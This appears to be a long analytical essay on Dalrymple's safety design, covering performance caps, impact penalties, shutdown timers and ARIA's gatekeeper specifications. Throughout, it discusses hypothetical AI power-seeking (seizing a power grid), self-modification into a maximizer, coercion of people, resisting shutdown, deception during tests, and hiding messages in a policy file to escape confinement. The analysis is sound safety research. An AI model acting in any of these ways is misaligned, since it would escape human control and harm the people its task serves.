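In the second row, the cap removes the power-seeking policy's advantage but doesn't make the modest policy score higher. Dalrymple adds a penalty on departures from the status quo so that it does. In the third row, the cap is two percentage points too high, so the power-seeking policy has the advantage again.

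So the cap must be no higher than $m$, the highest probability of success that an ordinary policy can reach. An ordinary policy can then tie with the power-seeking one, which would score higher under any larger cap. Nobody knows $m$ before the search, and it differs from task to task. A waterworks with three spare pumps might reach 98% easily, while one with leaking mains might be unable to reach it. Neither the list nor Dalrymple's replies in the discussion give a procedure for choosing the cap.

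It gets harder if the score depends on what the system can prove. Dalrymple told a sceptical commenter that a model-checker can guarantee sound bounds on a policy's probabilities in finite time, but that the bounds might be too loose to justify confidence in the policy, which would then stay in its box. If the modest policy really succeeds with probability 0.981 but the proof only establishes 0.96, the third row of the table applies to a search that scores proven bounds. Loose proofs may lower one policy's score more than the other's. A policy that controls the grid has removed many of the things that could go wrong, which might make its success easier to prove. The same problem arises if policies are scored by the worst distribution in a credal set. An unusually dry summer lowers the modest policy's worst case and may barely affect the other policy's.

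The performance people already accept could suggest a suitable cap. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) assumes that people demonstrating a task often aim for a result they find acceptable rather than the best possible one, and trains policies to surpass those aspiration levels. The town's human operators have presumably kept the taps running without seizing the grid. If they manage this in 96% of summers, then $m$ is at least 96%, and a cap at that level avoids the problem in the third row. However, the capped score gives no credit for doing better than the operators.

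Another possibility is to start with a high target and lower it if nothing reaches it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learning rule that values each option by multiplying the share of past trials in which the learner chose it by the amount its average result is above or below the target. Suppose the target is 0.98. An option that the learner has chosen 80% of the time, with an average of 0.96, has a value of $0.8 \times (-0.02) = -0.016$. An option chosen 20% of the time, with an average of 0.95, has a value of $0.2 \times (-0.03) = -0.006$, so the learner switches to it even though it is worse. With a target of 0.955, the first option's value becomes positive and the learner stays with it. The paper finds that exploration never settles when the target is out of reach, and it examines ways of adjusting the target from observations. When a learner is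 choosing between two pumps, this exploration wastes a little water, but a strong search that can't reach its target will keep looking through stranger and stranger policies.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to care about the exact level. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe once an AI system is capable enough, even though simple or even random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. Dalrymple wants to leave the search powerful and limit how people use it, so in his design the cap must partly replace limits on capabilities, which it can do only if it is set at the right level.

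### What else reaches the bar

Even a well-chosen cap only produces a tie among the policies that reach it, so the policy that seizes the grid remains acceptable, as it does under any satisficing rule. A policy that seizes the grid with probability 98.01% and otherwise does nothing is also acceptable, because its overall probability of success is almost exactly 98%, which earns the maximum score.

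A rule that stops at good enough may still pick such policies fairly often. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that many ways of choosing, including some that don't maximize anything, tend towards outcomes that keep options open. In one of its examples, the video game *Pac-Man*, the player can let a ghost end the game at once, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. A maximizer stays alive in four of the six possible orders. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 5, and chooses at random among acceptable outcomes, stays alive for certain in two of the orders and half the time in the other four. Its average is two thirds, the same as the maximizer's. Lowering the bar to 0 still gives two thirds, because all three outcomes are then acceptable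 and two of them require staying alive.

This result is an average over goals, however, and the council's goal is not chosen at random. Staying alive in *Pac-Man* is also very different from taking over a power grid. The result does show that a lower threshold can't be relied on to remove the tendency, and that there must be some way to choose among the policies that pass.

Stuart Armstrong's objection is more specific. Armstrong considers an agent that is content once the expected number of paperclips reaches nine, for instance because it is 90% sure that it has made ten. If the agent can modify itself, it has an easy way to reach the target, which is to become a maximizer. In general,

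$$E[U \mid \text{some agent maximizes } U] \ \ge\ E[U \mid \text{some agent satisfices } U]$$

since a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer's own plan would be complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the shorter route. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-made rules against this trick, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

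Several commenters asked why an agent that could already reach its target would bother to turn itself into a maximizer. One of them gave an example of an agent that can't reach its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows she will accept the nine because they meet her target, so her expected winnings are only 8.5. She therefore turns herself into a maximizer before the show, because she would then refuse the nine and her expected winnings would rise to exactly nine.

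Sally gets into trouble because she applies her standard to each move separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy, she would choose "refuse the first prize" and reach nine without rewriting anything. Dalrymple's rule scores whole policies, so it avoids this version of the problem. It doesn't avoid a problem raised by another commenter, that a policy can hand the task to a maximizing helper. For the waterworks, a policy that starts a powerful new optimizer and tells it to keep the taps running might well exceed 98%.

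Dalrymple's design has two defences against such a policy, because a high score is not enough for release. First, the proof has to cover everything the policy sets in motion, and it is very hard to prove anything useful about an optimizer that doesn't exist yet. Second, the policy has to meet a separate safety threshold. Armstrong's inequality implies that a maximizer would raise the probability of success, but the maximizer might also raise the probability of a violation above what the council allows. Both defences depend on the world-model. If the model treats a new optimizer as ordinary software running on the town's computers, the proof may succeed.

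### Using the freedom that a fixed level leaves

One of Armstrong's commenters thought that a satisficer might be made safe by a good enough rule for choosing between two ways of reaching its goal. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to supply such a rule. The project began with learning algorithms, ran into trouble with them, and moved to planning with an explicit world-model, partly under the influence of the Open Agency Architecture. Its agents receive "aspirations", which are constraints on what should happen, such as keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world economic output. Usually very few policies maximize a score, but a great many satisfy a constraint. The project aims to use that freedom to choose the safer ones.

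SatisfIA distinguishes this from satisficing. A satisficer still has an objective where more is better, and the project considers any such objective vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the project's simplest algorithm, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity exactly equal to a given value.

The algorithm meets the aspiration on average by taking intermediate steps. It calculates the lowest and highest expected totals still possible after each action, then picks one candidate action that falls at or below the aspiration and one at or above it. It randomizes between the two so that the average equals the aspiration. After seeing what happened, it adjusts the aspiration and repeats the process. Tossing a weighted coin and then either maximizing or minimizing would be easier, but the results could be terrible.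 SatisfIA points out that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate could get the average temperature right by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose the aspiration is three apples on average and the agent takes public transport. The expected total can then be anything from two to four apples, so three is the halfway point. If the agent reaches the market, the possible totals run from three to six, so it moves its aspiration to the new halfway point, 4.5, and tosses a fair coin to choose between three apples and six. The expected total for the whole trip is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4.5 = 3$ apples. The project proved that this method always meets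 the aspiration on average, provided that the world-model is correct and the aspiration was achievable to begin with.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the method to several quantities at once. One special case is almost exactly the town council's problem. The user names some desirable events, each of which should have a probability of at least $\alpha$, and some undesirable ones, each of which should have a probability of at most $\beta$. For one event of each kind, with a performance bar of 98% and a safety bar of 0.5%, the set of acceptable results is

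$$[0.98,\ 1] \times [0,\ 0.005]$$

where the first number is the probability of success and the second is the probability of a violation. The paper suggests that aspirations of this type could eventually be useful for "provably safe" AI, and cites the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

With two quantities, every policy is a point on a plane. The algorithm first finds three reference policies whose points form a triangle that overlaps the acceptable rectangle. It then goes through the same steps at every decision:

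- It picks one action freely, using whatever safety criteria the designers have supplied, and three correcting actions that each pull towards a different corner of the triangle.
- It shifts the set of acceptable results, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what each of these four actions can still achieve.
- It calculates probabilities for the four actions that keep the average inside the acceptable set, and makes the free choice as likely as possible.
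- It draws an action at random with those probabilities, observes the result and carries an adjusted target forward.

The guarantee holds for finite models in which the same state never recurs and the agent knows the probabilities. Extending it to credal sets would need further work. The running time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model, which is efficient for a planning algorithm but far too slow for a model that lists every state of a real town.

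Setting the target too high causes problems here too. If no ordinary policy scores above 0.96 and seizing the grid scores 0.9999, the agent can average 0.98 only by seizing the grid about half the time. This is still worrying, but it is better than Dalrymple's capped rule without a penalty, which would choose the power-seeking policy outright. With a target of 0.96, the agent does not need to seize the grid, and whether it does so anyway depends on the safety criteria.

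Dima and colleagues discuss several candidate measures. One is an agent's "disordering potential", which is how unpredictable it could make the world if it tried. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing similar work. They advise against strictly minimizing any of these measures, since that would bring back the dangers of optimizing an imperfect score. Their agent only leans towards safer actions and otherwise chooses at random, because they think a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

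Finding good criteria has been difficult even in tiny examples. In one, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can take at most six a day. SatisfIA tried a criterion that penalized aspirations close to the limits of what was possible, hoping the agent would behave moderately. The agent took six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then rested. A second criterion penalized large daily harvests directly. The agent then did nothing for four days, took two apples on the fifth, and had to take six on each of the last two. With the two criteria added together, it still took six apples on the first day. The project attributed these results to evaluating only one step ahead, and turned to measures such as disordering potential that take later actions into account.

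Armstrong's worry also remains. According to a footnote in the project's introduction, an agent might "outsource" maximization to others. The footnote suggests a further rule against causing other agents to maximize, but leaves this outside the project's scope.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take a different direction from Heitzig's earlier work. They propose that an AI system should increase people's power, measured roughly by how many different goals each person could achieve. The system maximizes this "softly", making better actions more likely but never certain, to avoid the risks of over-optimization. There is no level at which it has done enough. For each goal, they raise the person's chance of achieving it to an exponent greater than 1, typically 2, and add up the results. Going from 98% to 99.99% therefore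 counts for slightly more than the same increase lower down, whereas under Dalrymple's cap it counts for nothing. However, their rule concerns what people can achieve, while Dalrymple's concerns how certain an AI system is of completing its own task.

The follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives much of the formula from axioms and argues that it would give a system reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. Its evidence is a set of stylized situations, and it leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

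## August 2023: further limits on a policy that passes

With the cap at 98%, the modest policy for the waterworks and the policy that seizes the power grid can tie for the top score, and the search may return either. Dalrymple writes in *A list of core AI safety problems* that the policy that is easiest to find may involve "an unacceptable degree of power-seeking and control over irrelevant variables". He therefore added a penalty for changing the world, deliberate uncertainty about people, a deadline, and a limit on how complicated a policy may be.

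### A penalty for changing the world

The penalty compares two courses of events in the model. One follows if the policy runs. The other is the "status quo", which Dalrymple defines as the course in which no powerful AI systems take any action. The further apart they are, the more the policy loses. He gives no formula, but one could write

$$S(\pi) = \min\big(P_\pi(\text{success}),\ 0.98\big) - \lambda D(\pi)$$

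where $D(\pi)$ is the distance from the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the town's engineers, working without AI, keep the taps running all summer with probability 0.90. The modest policy raises this to 0.96 and changes little else, so its $D$ is 0.01. The power-seeking policy reaches 0.9999 with a $D$ of 0.30. The cap is two points too high for the modest policy, which would lose without a penalty. With one, it wins if

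$$0.96 - 0.01\lambda > 0.98 - 0.30\lambda$$

which holds once $\lambda$ is above about 0.07. If $\lambda$ is above 6, even the modest policy's small changes cost more than they gain, and leaving the engineers in charge scores best. Any weight between those two figures gives the right answer, so the penalty breaks ties and also makes the exact level of the cap matter less.

Dalrymple's baseline is a status quo without powerful AI, rather than a forecast. If a company were about to release a dangerous AI system, a forecast would include the release, so measuring change from it would penalise a policy that prevented the release. Under Dalrymple's baseline, preventing the release brings the world closer to the status quo. That suits a plan for ending the acute risk period, but the same penalty would also favour suppressing a harmless AI system that people wanted.

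### Keeping people unpredictable

Dalrymple saw that the penalty creates a new incentive for a system to reduce $D$ by taking control of irrelevant things and making them behave as predicted. Suppose the model predicts that every household waters its garden in the evening, but on any given day one household in ten does something else. If $D$ is the share of households that depart from the prediction, a controller that leaves them alone scores 0.1. A controller that cuts the water pressure to gardens at all other hours scores 0, so the penalty favours the controller that coerces households.

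His remedy is a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions. Suppose the credal set also contains a model in which households prefer to water in the morning, and nobody can say how likely either model is. In each model, $D$ measures departures from what that model predicts:

| Policy | $D$ if people prefer evenings | $D$ if people prefer mornings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave households alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
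| Force evening watering | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Force morning watering | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving people alone now costs least. Even tossing a coin between the two kinds of coercion gives 0.5 in both models.

The result depends on several assumptions. The penalty must use the worst case, because if a designer averaged the models and gave evenings a weight of 99%, the penalty for forced evening watering would be only 0.01. Each model must also supply its own status quo. If evening watering were the reference in both, the penalty for forcing it would be 0 in both, while the penalty for leaving people alone would be at least 0.9 in the second model. The added uncertainty would then make coercion more attractive.

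A policy that can learn is harder to guard against. If households have fixed habits, the controller can watch for a week, work out which model is right and enforce that habit for the other 85 days of the summer. Its average $D$ is below 0.01 in both models, which is better than leaving people alone. Preventing this requires the uncertainty to reset with every decision, so that watching a household water its garden on seven evenings doesn't help the controller predict the eighth.

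Such wide uncertainty makes the threshold harder to meet. A controller that must handle any pattern of demand needs more pumps than one designed for low morning demand. If the credal set allows for residents digging up the mains, no policy can be proved to have a 98% chance of success. Dalrymple doesn't specify how wide the set should be.

### The objection that everything changes everything

A commenter asked how Dalrymple would define "divergence", and how the definition would make an AI system leave people alone while still achieving its goals. The commenter pointed out that anything useful the system does will have "butterfly effects on the future", and that the rule has to permit those effects while forbidding propaganda.

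The objection is serious because the penalty works only if useful policies change the world much less than dangerous ones do. Suppose a repair crew's van blocks a street, a driver takes another route and avoids a collision, and by August hundreds of lives have gone differently. If $D$ is measured person by person, it might be 0.30 for the modest policy and 0.31 for the power-seeking one. The modest policy then beats the power-seeking one only if $\lambda$ is above 2, and beats doing nothing only if $\lambda$ is below 0.2, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

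A coarser measure that compares totals would bring the modest policy's $D$ back down, because the van changes who has a collision but hardly changes how many collisions the town has. But somebody has to choose the totals, and a policy could change anything they leave out without increasing $D$. The intended result also counts as a change. Keeping water running in a town where the taps would have failed is a small change, but ending the acute risk period would alter a large part of the world. Designers would have to exempt the intended changes and their consequences, which requires a definition of "irrelevant variables".

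Another participant wrote the only reply to the commenter's questions and admitted that it didn't answer them directly. This participant thought propaganda might be unnecessary, since the plan already requires worldwide agreement to follow its results, and AI would by then have automated much of science and the economy. The participant also thought a time limit would make a plan less likely to involve changing people's values, although some such interference was inevitable. These points suggest why a policy might have little use for propaganda, but they don't define the penalty, so the commenter's question is still open.

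Any definition would also need a model of whatever might diverge. Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, made this point as part of a wider criticism quoted in the newsletter *AI #27*. Leahy thought that modelling everything important in the world and verifying all the software would take several decades and at least a trillion dollars. He considered that a bargain, but thought no civilisation as badly coordinated as ours could do it before somebody built something dangerous. Dalrymple himself gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

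### Persuasion by accident and by design

The exchange about divergence began with a catastrophe in which AI-powered "memetic warfare" leaves everybody effectively insane. Engineers can write down a legal limit for chlorine, but the commenter argued that to do the same for bad persuasion, they would need to know whether an argument was leading people to something false or contrary to their real values. That might require a complete account of human values, or a solution to metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Dai likewise writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a defence against AI-powered manipulation may depend on solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades.

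Dalrymple's answer separates accidents from misuse. To prevent an accident, the only argument the people in charge accept from a superintelligence is a demonstration that a much smaller policy network satisfies the specification when acting in the model. Such an argument contains no claims about what anybody ought to want. People settle those questions earlier, while drafting the specification with help from AI systems no smarter than humans. Dalrymple also wants people to react to simulated outcomes only to spot forgotten safety requirements. The search never optimizes for their approval, so it does not select for outcomes that fool them.

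These measures protect only the people who oversee the search. The deployed policy also affects everyone else. It might, for instance, text residents to ask them to save water. To protect them, Dalrymple relies on the divergence penalty and the uncertainty about human behaviour. If the credal set allows people to respond to a message in many different ways, the search can't design a campaign that works in every model, and the campaign's worst-case divergence will be large. This defence is attractive because nobody has to define manipulation. However, it may also penalize an honest warning to boil the water, and it depends on a definition of divergence that is missing.

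In the case of misuse, someone replaces the uncertainty with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. Dalrymple wrote that the superintelligence would still produce only factual claims about a policy, but that the policy would probably go on to argue with people about what they should want. He placed this danger under a different problem on his list, others deploying unsafe AI, for which he proposed worldwide limits on computing power and monitoring to enforce them.

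The distinction is reasonable, but misuse is hard to separate from ordinary improvement. A water company would like to know how customers respond to prices and warnings, because that knowledge helps it maintain supply. Each refinement of the model might raise the provable chance of success while making people easier to manipulate. The proof checker wouldn't reject the model for this, so somebody would have to review it for excessive knowledge about people as well as for errors.

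### A deadline

A system benefits from gaining power only if it has time to use it. Dalrymple therefore wants to replace the shutdown button with a "shutdown timer", which runs out whatever the system does. A button gives a system a reason to stop people from pressing it or, if designers make shutdown too rewarding, to get them to press it. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to remove both incentives. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts six research agendas that bear on the underlying problem, compared with 24 on the difficulty of specifying values.

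Dalrymple had worked out the idea in an earlier post, as an answer to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. It can still fetch the coffee today, he replied, if it's dead tomorrow. In a simplified version of his construction, the system earns between 0 and 1 for its task over the whole run and loses $C$ if it is still running at the deadline. Nothing later enters the score. A policy that shuts down in time with probability $p$ therefore has an average score of at most

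$$1 - (1-p)\,C$$

A policy that is certain to shut down in time scores at least 0, even if it achieves nothing. If such a policy exists, the best policy can't average less than 0, so $p$ must be at least $1 - 1/C$. With $C = 100$, the best policy has at least a 99% probability of shutting down in time. This proof uses ordinary averages, and Dalrymple doesn't explain how to combine the penalty with a capped probability.

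Demanding near-certainty here can backfire. Suppose there is always a one-in-a-million chance that the shutdown fails without anyone noticing. The expected penalty from that chance is 0.001 when $C = 1{,}000$, but when $C = 1{,}000{,}000$ it equals the value of the entire task, so the system might build a successor that outlives the deadline to make sure the original stays off. Dalrymple responded that a moderate penalty wouldn't make building a successor worthwhile.

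The deadline rules out the largest gains a system could seek, such as control of everything humanity could ever reach, and limits the smaller ones. Dalrymple's example is a robot that folds laundry for ten minutes. If seizing the world takes a day, the robot has no reason to start. If it can prevent anyone from switching it off in two minutes, doing so uses a fifth of its folding time, which is worthwhile if the chance of an early shutdown is above 20%. So the deadline doesn't make a system accept an early shutdown, which a shutdown button is supposed to do.

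The protection is strong for a policy that opens a valve for one minute but much weaker for the top-level policy. Dalrymple conceded that any set of actions and length of time sufficient to save the world would also be sufficient to take control of it. He also accepted a commenter's point that agents with longer horizons may offer a time-limited system help today in return for something that benefits them later, such as a lasting machine that gathers resources.

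Under the August list, another commenter asked whether the protection from catastrophe should last forever or only for a fixed time. If it was temporary, an unfriendly AI system could wait for it to end, unless the policy also blocked every powerful system that people hadn't approved. Dalrymple answered that it would be temporary. People could change course when the timer ran out, but the specification would have to keep most of them "physically and mentally intact". If a policy damaged their judgement within a week, they would have little chance of noticing by a weekly deadline.

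A timer in the score doesn't guarantee that a trained network has learned to stop, either. When a commenter asked what would prevent the system from persuading people to ignore the timer, Dalrymple answered that it would have no reason to, unless training had given it an unintended goal. He relies on formal verification to rule out that case.

### Less room for a hidden message

The limits so far concern what a policy does. Dalrymple also worried that a superintelligence confined to a secure computer could hide a message in the policy file it hands over, and that the message might help it escape. His first defence is to limit and penalize the complexity of extracted plans, so that a message the size of a superintelligence won't fit.

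A policy network might consist of ten million numbers, each stored in 16 bits. If the last four bits of each number have almost no effect on the pumps, they can carry 40 million bits, or five megabytes, without changing anything the model-checker examines. A superintelligence made up of a trillion such numbers would take up two terabytes, 400,000 times as much. Five megabytes can't hold a copy of it but can easily hold instructions to an accomplice. Dalrymple therefore adds strict control over who can reach the hardware, so that nobody is in a position to help.

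The performance threshold makes this problem worse. If a million policies pass, a search can signal about 20 bits through which one it picks, and a lower threshold lets more policies pass. A complexity penalty helps by favouring the simplest policy that passes, though that policy may perform slightly worse. The penalty does little against a policy that hands the task to a powerful new optimizer, since a few lines of code may be enough to start one.

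### A minimum for every party

The last item on the list is again about the bargain between stakeholders. The December outline did not specify a bargaining rule, and Dalrymple now proposes a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy". The minimum each party will accept is its average result from a lottery in which a randomly chosen party selects its favourite policy. Nash's rule then applies to the gains above those minimums. In the discussion, Dalrymple explained that the chosen party may select only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence.

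In the earlier three-policy example, households would choose C, worth 9 to them and 3 to farms, and farms would choose B, worth 6.5 to households and 6 to farms. If each has an even chance of being dictator, households expect 7.75 and farms 4.5. None of the three policies reaches both figures, so the search would have to find another, worth perhaps 8 and 5, or fall back on the lottery. These minimums are performance thresholds of a sort, but they derive from the parties' preferences, not from a decision about what is enough. Finding a policy that households like more than C would raise their minimum, which restores some of the incentive to keep searching that a fixed threshold removes.

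A commenter argued that there might be no Pareto improvements. If two people each think that heretics must suffer, and they define heresy so differently that everybody is a heretic to at least one of them, then any policy that improves anyone's life makes the world worse in the eyes of one of the two. Under Dalrymple's explanation, such people couldn't have heretics tortured, since torture would leave the victims worse off than they would have been without superintelligence, but they could still veto every benefit. Counting only each person's own health, freedom and resources in the bargain could avoid this veto, but then somebody would have to decide which preferences count.

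## February 2024: the safety bar in ARIA's programme thesis

The August 2023 list used a single figure of 98% for the task, for safety or for both. The programme thesis that Dalrymple published in February 2024, as a programme director at ARIA, has a separate number for safety, $p$. He called the workflow that uses this number a "gatekeeper" because an AI system may act only after a trusted program has checked a proof that its risk is at most $p$. The formulas below come from version 1.1 of the thesis, which he released after a first round of public feedback.

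### A rule for every starting condition

People deploy a system under this rule only if

$$P(\text{trajectory is unsafe} \mid C) \le p\% \quad \text{for every } C \in I$$

Each $C$ is a possible starting condition for the system. For the waterworks, it could be the water level in the tower and a list of the pumps that are running. $I$ is the infinite family of all plausible starting conditions. Chance still matters, because a pump may break in July whatever the situation was in June, but the rule never averages over starting conditions.

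Dalrymple contrasts this with two common ways of testing AI models. In an evaluation, testers ask a model a finite set of questions, estimate how often the answers are unsafe, and release the model if the estimate is at most $p\%$. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers, and the developer releases the model if they can't. An evaluation can use the same $p$ as the gatekeeper, so the two differ in the cases they cover.

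Suppose a controller overdoses the water whenever the main pump is broken and the tower is nearly full, which happens in one summer in 20,000. A test on 1,000 simulated summers has a 95% chance of missing the flaw. The average risk is 0.005%, so the controller would meet a bar of 0.01% even if that risk were known exactly. But an intruder who learned of the flaw could break the pump on purpose, and its rarity would no longer protect anybody. Under the gatekeeper rule, a broken pump with a nearly full tower is one of the conditions in $I$. The controller is almost certain to do harm under that condition, so it fails.

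Dalrymple wanted the bar to stop people from releasing a system merely because nothing went wrong in the cases they had tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons to distrust such trials. A backdoor planted in a model can be cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while modern engineering theory has brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. ARIA likewise presents its aim as the kind of guarantee people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

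A proof can cover infinitely many conditions, but people still have to choose them. In the gatekeeper workflow, the set of conditions, $I$, is part of the safety specification, and shrinking it makes any value of $p$ easier to meet. If the council leaves burst mains out of $I$, a certificate for 0.01% doesn't apply to a summer that begins with a burst main.

The AI systems in the workflow all start from frontier models, the most capable general models available. Assistants of roughly human ability help people write the world-model and the specifications, and people review every change. A proof-search system, which may be far beyond human ability, looks for a certificate. A training loop trains another model into a policy that is easier to verify. Dalrymple allows more capable systems where a checker can judge the output than where people have to.

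### Harm compared with doing nothing

The thesis gives one example of a complete safety specification. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$P_{\omega \sim \Omega}\Big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v, W_{\text{AI}}(\omega))\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v, W_{\text{nothing}}(\omega))\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

- $\omega$ is one draw of everything that the controller doesn't decide, such as the weather and the pump failures, and $\Omega$ is the space of possible draws with their probabilities.
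- $W_{\text{AI}}(\omega)$ is the course of events that the world-model produces from that draw with the AI controller in charge.
- $W_{\text{nothing}}(\omega)$ is the course of events from the same draw if the AI does nothing.
- $\text{Harmed}(v, W)$ is true if person $v$ comes to harm in that course of events.
- $\exists v$ means that the statement holds for at least one person.

So the probability that somebody comes to harm who would have been fine without the AI must be below one in ten thousand. The scenarios with and without the AI use the same random draw, so a resident who falls ill in a drought in both doesn't count against the controller.

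Because the formula uses the words "at least one person", the number of people harmed doesn't affect the result. A summer in which the controller makes one extra person ill counts the same as a summer in which it poisons the whole town.

The formula also compares outcomes person by person. Suppose three residents would fall ill without the AI, and only one falls ill with it, but that one would otherwise have stayed well. This summer counts as a violation even though the town is better off. This strictness protects individuals from being traded off against each other, but it also counts the harm when a repair van blocks a street and changes which drivers have collisions. In a world-model that included traffic, almost any useful controller would change who gets hurt in almost every summer, and the probability in the formula would approach 1. When Dalrymple revised the thesis in August 2024,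 he wrote that specifications should focus on "harm that might be caused from within the system itself". This would exclude the collisions, if someone can define what lies within the system.

What the formula permits depends on the definition of "doing nothing". If it means stopping the pumps, then the taps run dry and every resident comes to harm in the comparison case. The formula then permits a controller that poisons everyone, because nobody would have been fine without the AI. To prevent this, the council would have to define doing nothing as leaving the present operators in charge.

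An appendix to the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues defines harm in a way that avoids this problem. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default utility. An event harms somebody if it causes an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. If good health has a utility of 1, a mild illness 0.6 and the default is 0.9, a controller that makes a resident ill has harmed them, because dosing the water correctly would have kept them healthy. This holds even though shutting down the pumps would have been worse. But somebody has to choose the default, and at 0.5 the same illness would no longer count as harm. The paper offers the definition only as a starting point.

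The August 2024 thesis refers to this work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others, and renames the predicate to "Injured". The new name is clearer because an injury is a fact about one course of events, whereas harm is a comparison between two. The thesis also mentions a decision rule that weights probability distributions differently, so an implausible one counts less than it would in an ordinary credal set.

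### What one in ten thousand leaves open

The formula applies to one deployment. If 1,000 towns install controllers that each just meet the limit, and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one of them harms somebody is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

With 10,000 towns, the combined risk is about 63%. To keep it at one in ten thousand across 1,000 towns, each controller would need a limit of about one in ten million.

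The failures may well not be independent, since the towns would probably run copies of the same software. In the extreme case, either all the controllers fail or none do. The chance of any harm then stays at one in ten thousand, but a failure would harm all 1,000 towns at once. The average number of towns harmed is 0.1 whether the controllers fail independently or all together. A separate limit for each town doesn't distinguish between these cases, although a government would care about the difference.

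The formula also has no stated duration, which any safety bar needs. In his revised thesis, Dalrymple asks for guarantees over a finite period, so the designers of each application would have to specify how long that period is.

Dalrymple uses $10^{-4}$ only as an example and doesn't derive it. In a game-theoretic appendix, he assumes a 0.6% accident probability for safe designs, but that is an input to a model of competition between AI developers, not a limit on a policy.

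### A certificate in full

The thesis gives a general form for the statements that certificates should prove: if condition $A$ holds at one time, the probability that $B$ holds at a later time lies between a lower and an upper bound. For example, if the tower is half full at six in the morning, the probability that it is empty by midnight is between 0 and 0.01%. An upper bound can limit the probability of harm, and a lower bound can guarantee a minimum probability of success.

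Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes one that does both, the "reach-avoid supermartingale", which Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average next value is never higher than its present value, like a gambler's money in a casino.

Divide the states of the system into a target, an unsafe set and everything else. Let $r$ be the required probability that the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state on the way, and let $\lambda = 1/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 95%, $\lambda$ is 20. The certificate is a function $V$ that gives every state a number and meets four conditions:

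- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where $V$ is at most $\lambda$, the average value of $V$ one step later is lower than its present value by at least $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed positive number.

To see why this is enough, follow the system and stop the clock when it enters the target or when $V$ reaches $\lambda$, whichever happens first. Call the stopping time $T$. Let $X_t$ equal $V$ until the clock stops. After that, keep $X_t$ at 0 if the system reached the target and at $\lambda$ if $V$ became too high. Neither of these values is higher than $V$ was at the moment of stopping, so the average of $X_t$ still falls by at least $\varepsilon$ for every step that the clock is running:

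$$E[X_{t+1}] \le E[X_t] - \varepsilon\, P(T > t)$$

$X_t$ starts at 1 or less and never becomes negative, so the total fall can't exceed 1. Adding up all the steps gives

$$\varepsilon\, E[T] \le 1$$

The clock therefore stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, and the system can't wander forever between success and failure. (Žikelić and colleagues prove that it stops by using a convergence theorem for supermartingales. The sum also limits the time.)

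Now let $q$ be the probability that the clock stops because $V$ reached $\lambda$. In the end, $X_t$ equals $\lambda$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $q\lambda$. That average can't be higher than the starting value, which gives

$$q\lambda \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{1}{\lambda} = 1 - r$$

Every unsafe state has a $V$ of at least $\lambda$, so the system can't enter one without stopping the clock. In all other cases it reaches the target. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least $r$.

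A small example shows what such a proof can and can't establish. Suppose a tower has seven levels, from 0 (full, the target) to 6 (dry, unsafe), and starts at level 1. Each hour the pumps bring it one level closer to full with probability 80%, and otherwise demand takes it one level closer to dry. Let $V = 3^{k-1}$ at level $k$. This equals 1 at the start and 243 when the tower is dry. One hour later its average is

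$$0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3}V + 0.2 \times 3V \approx 0.87\,V$$

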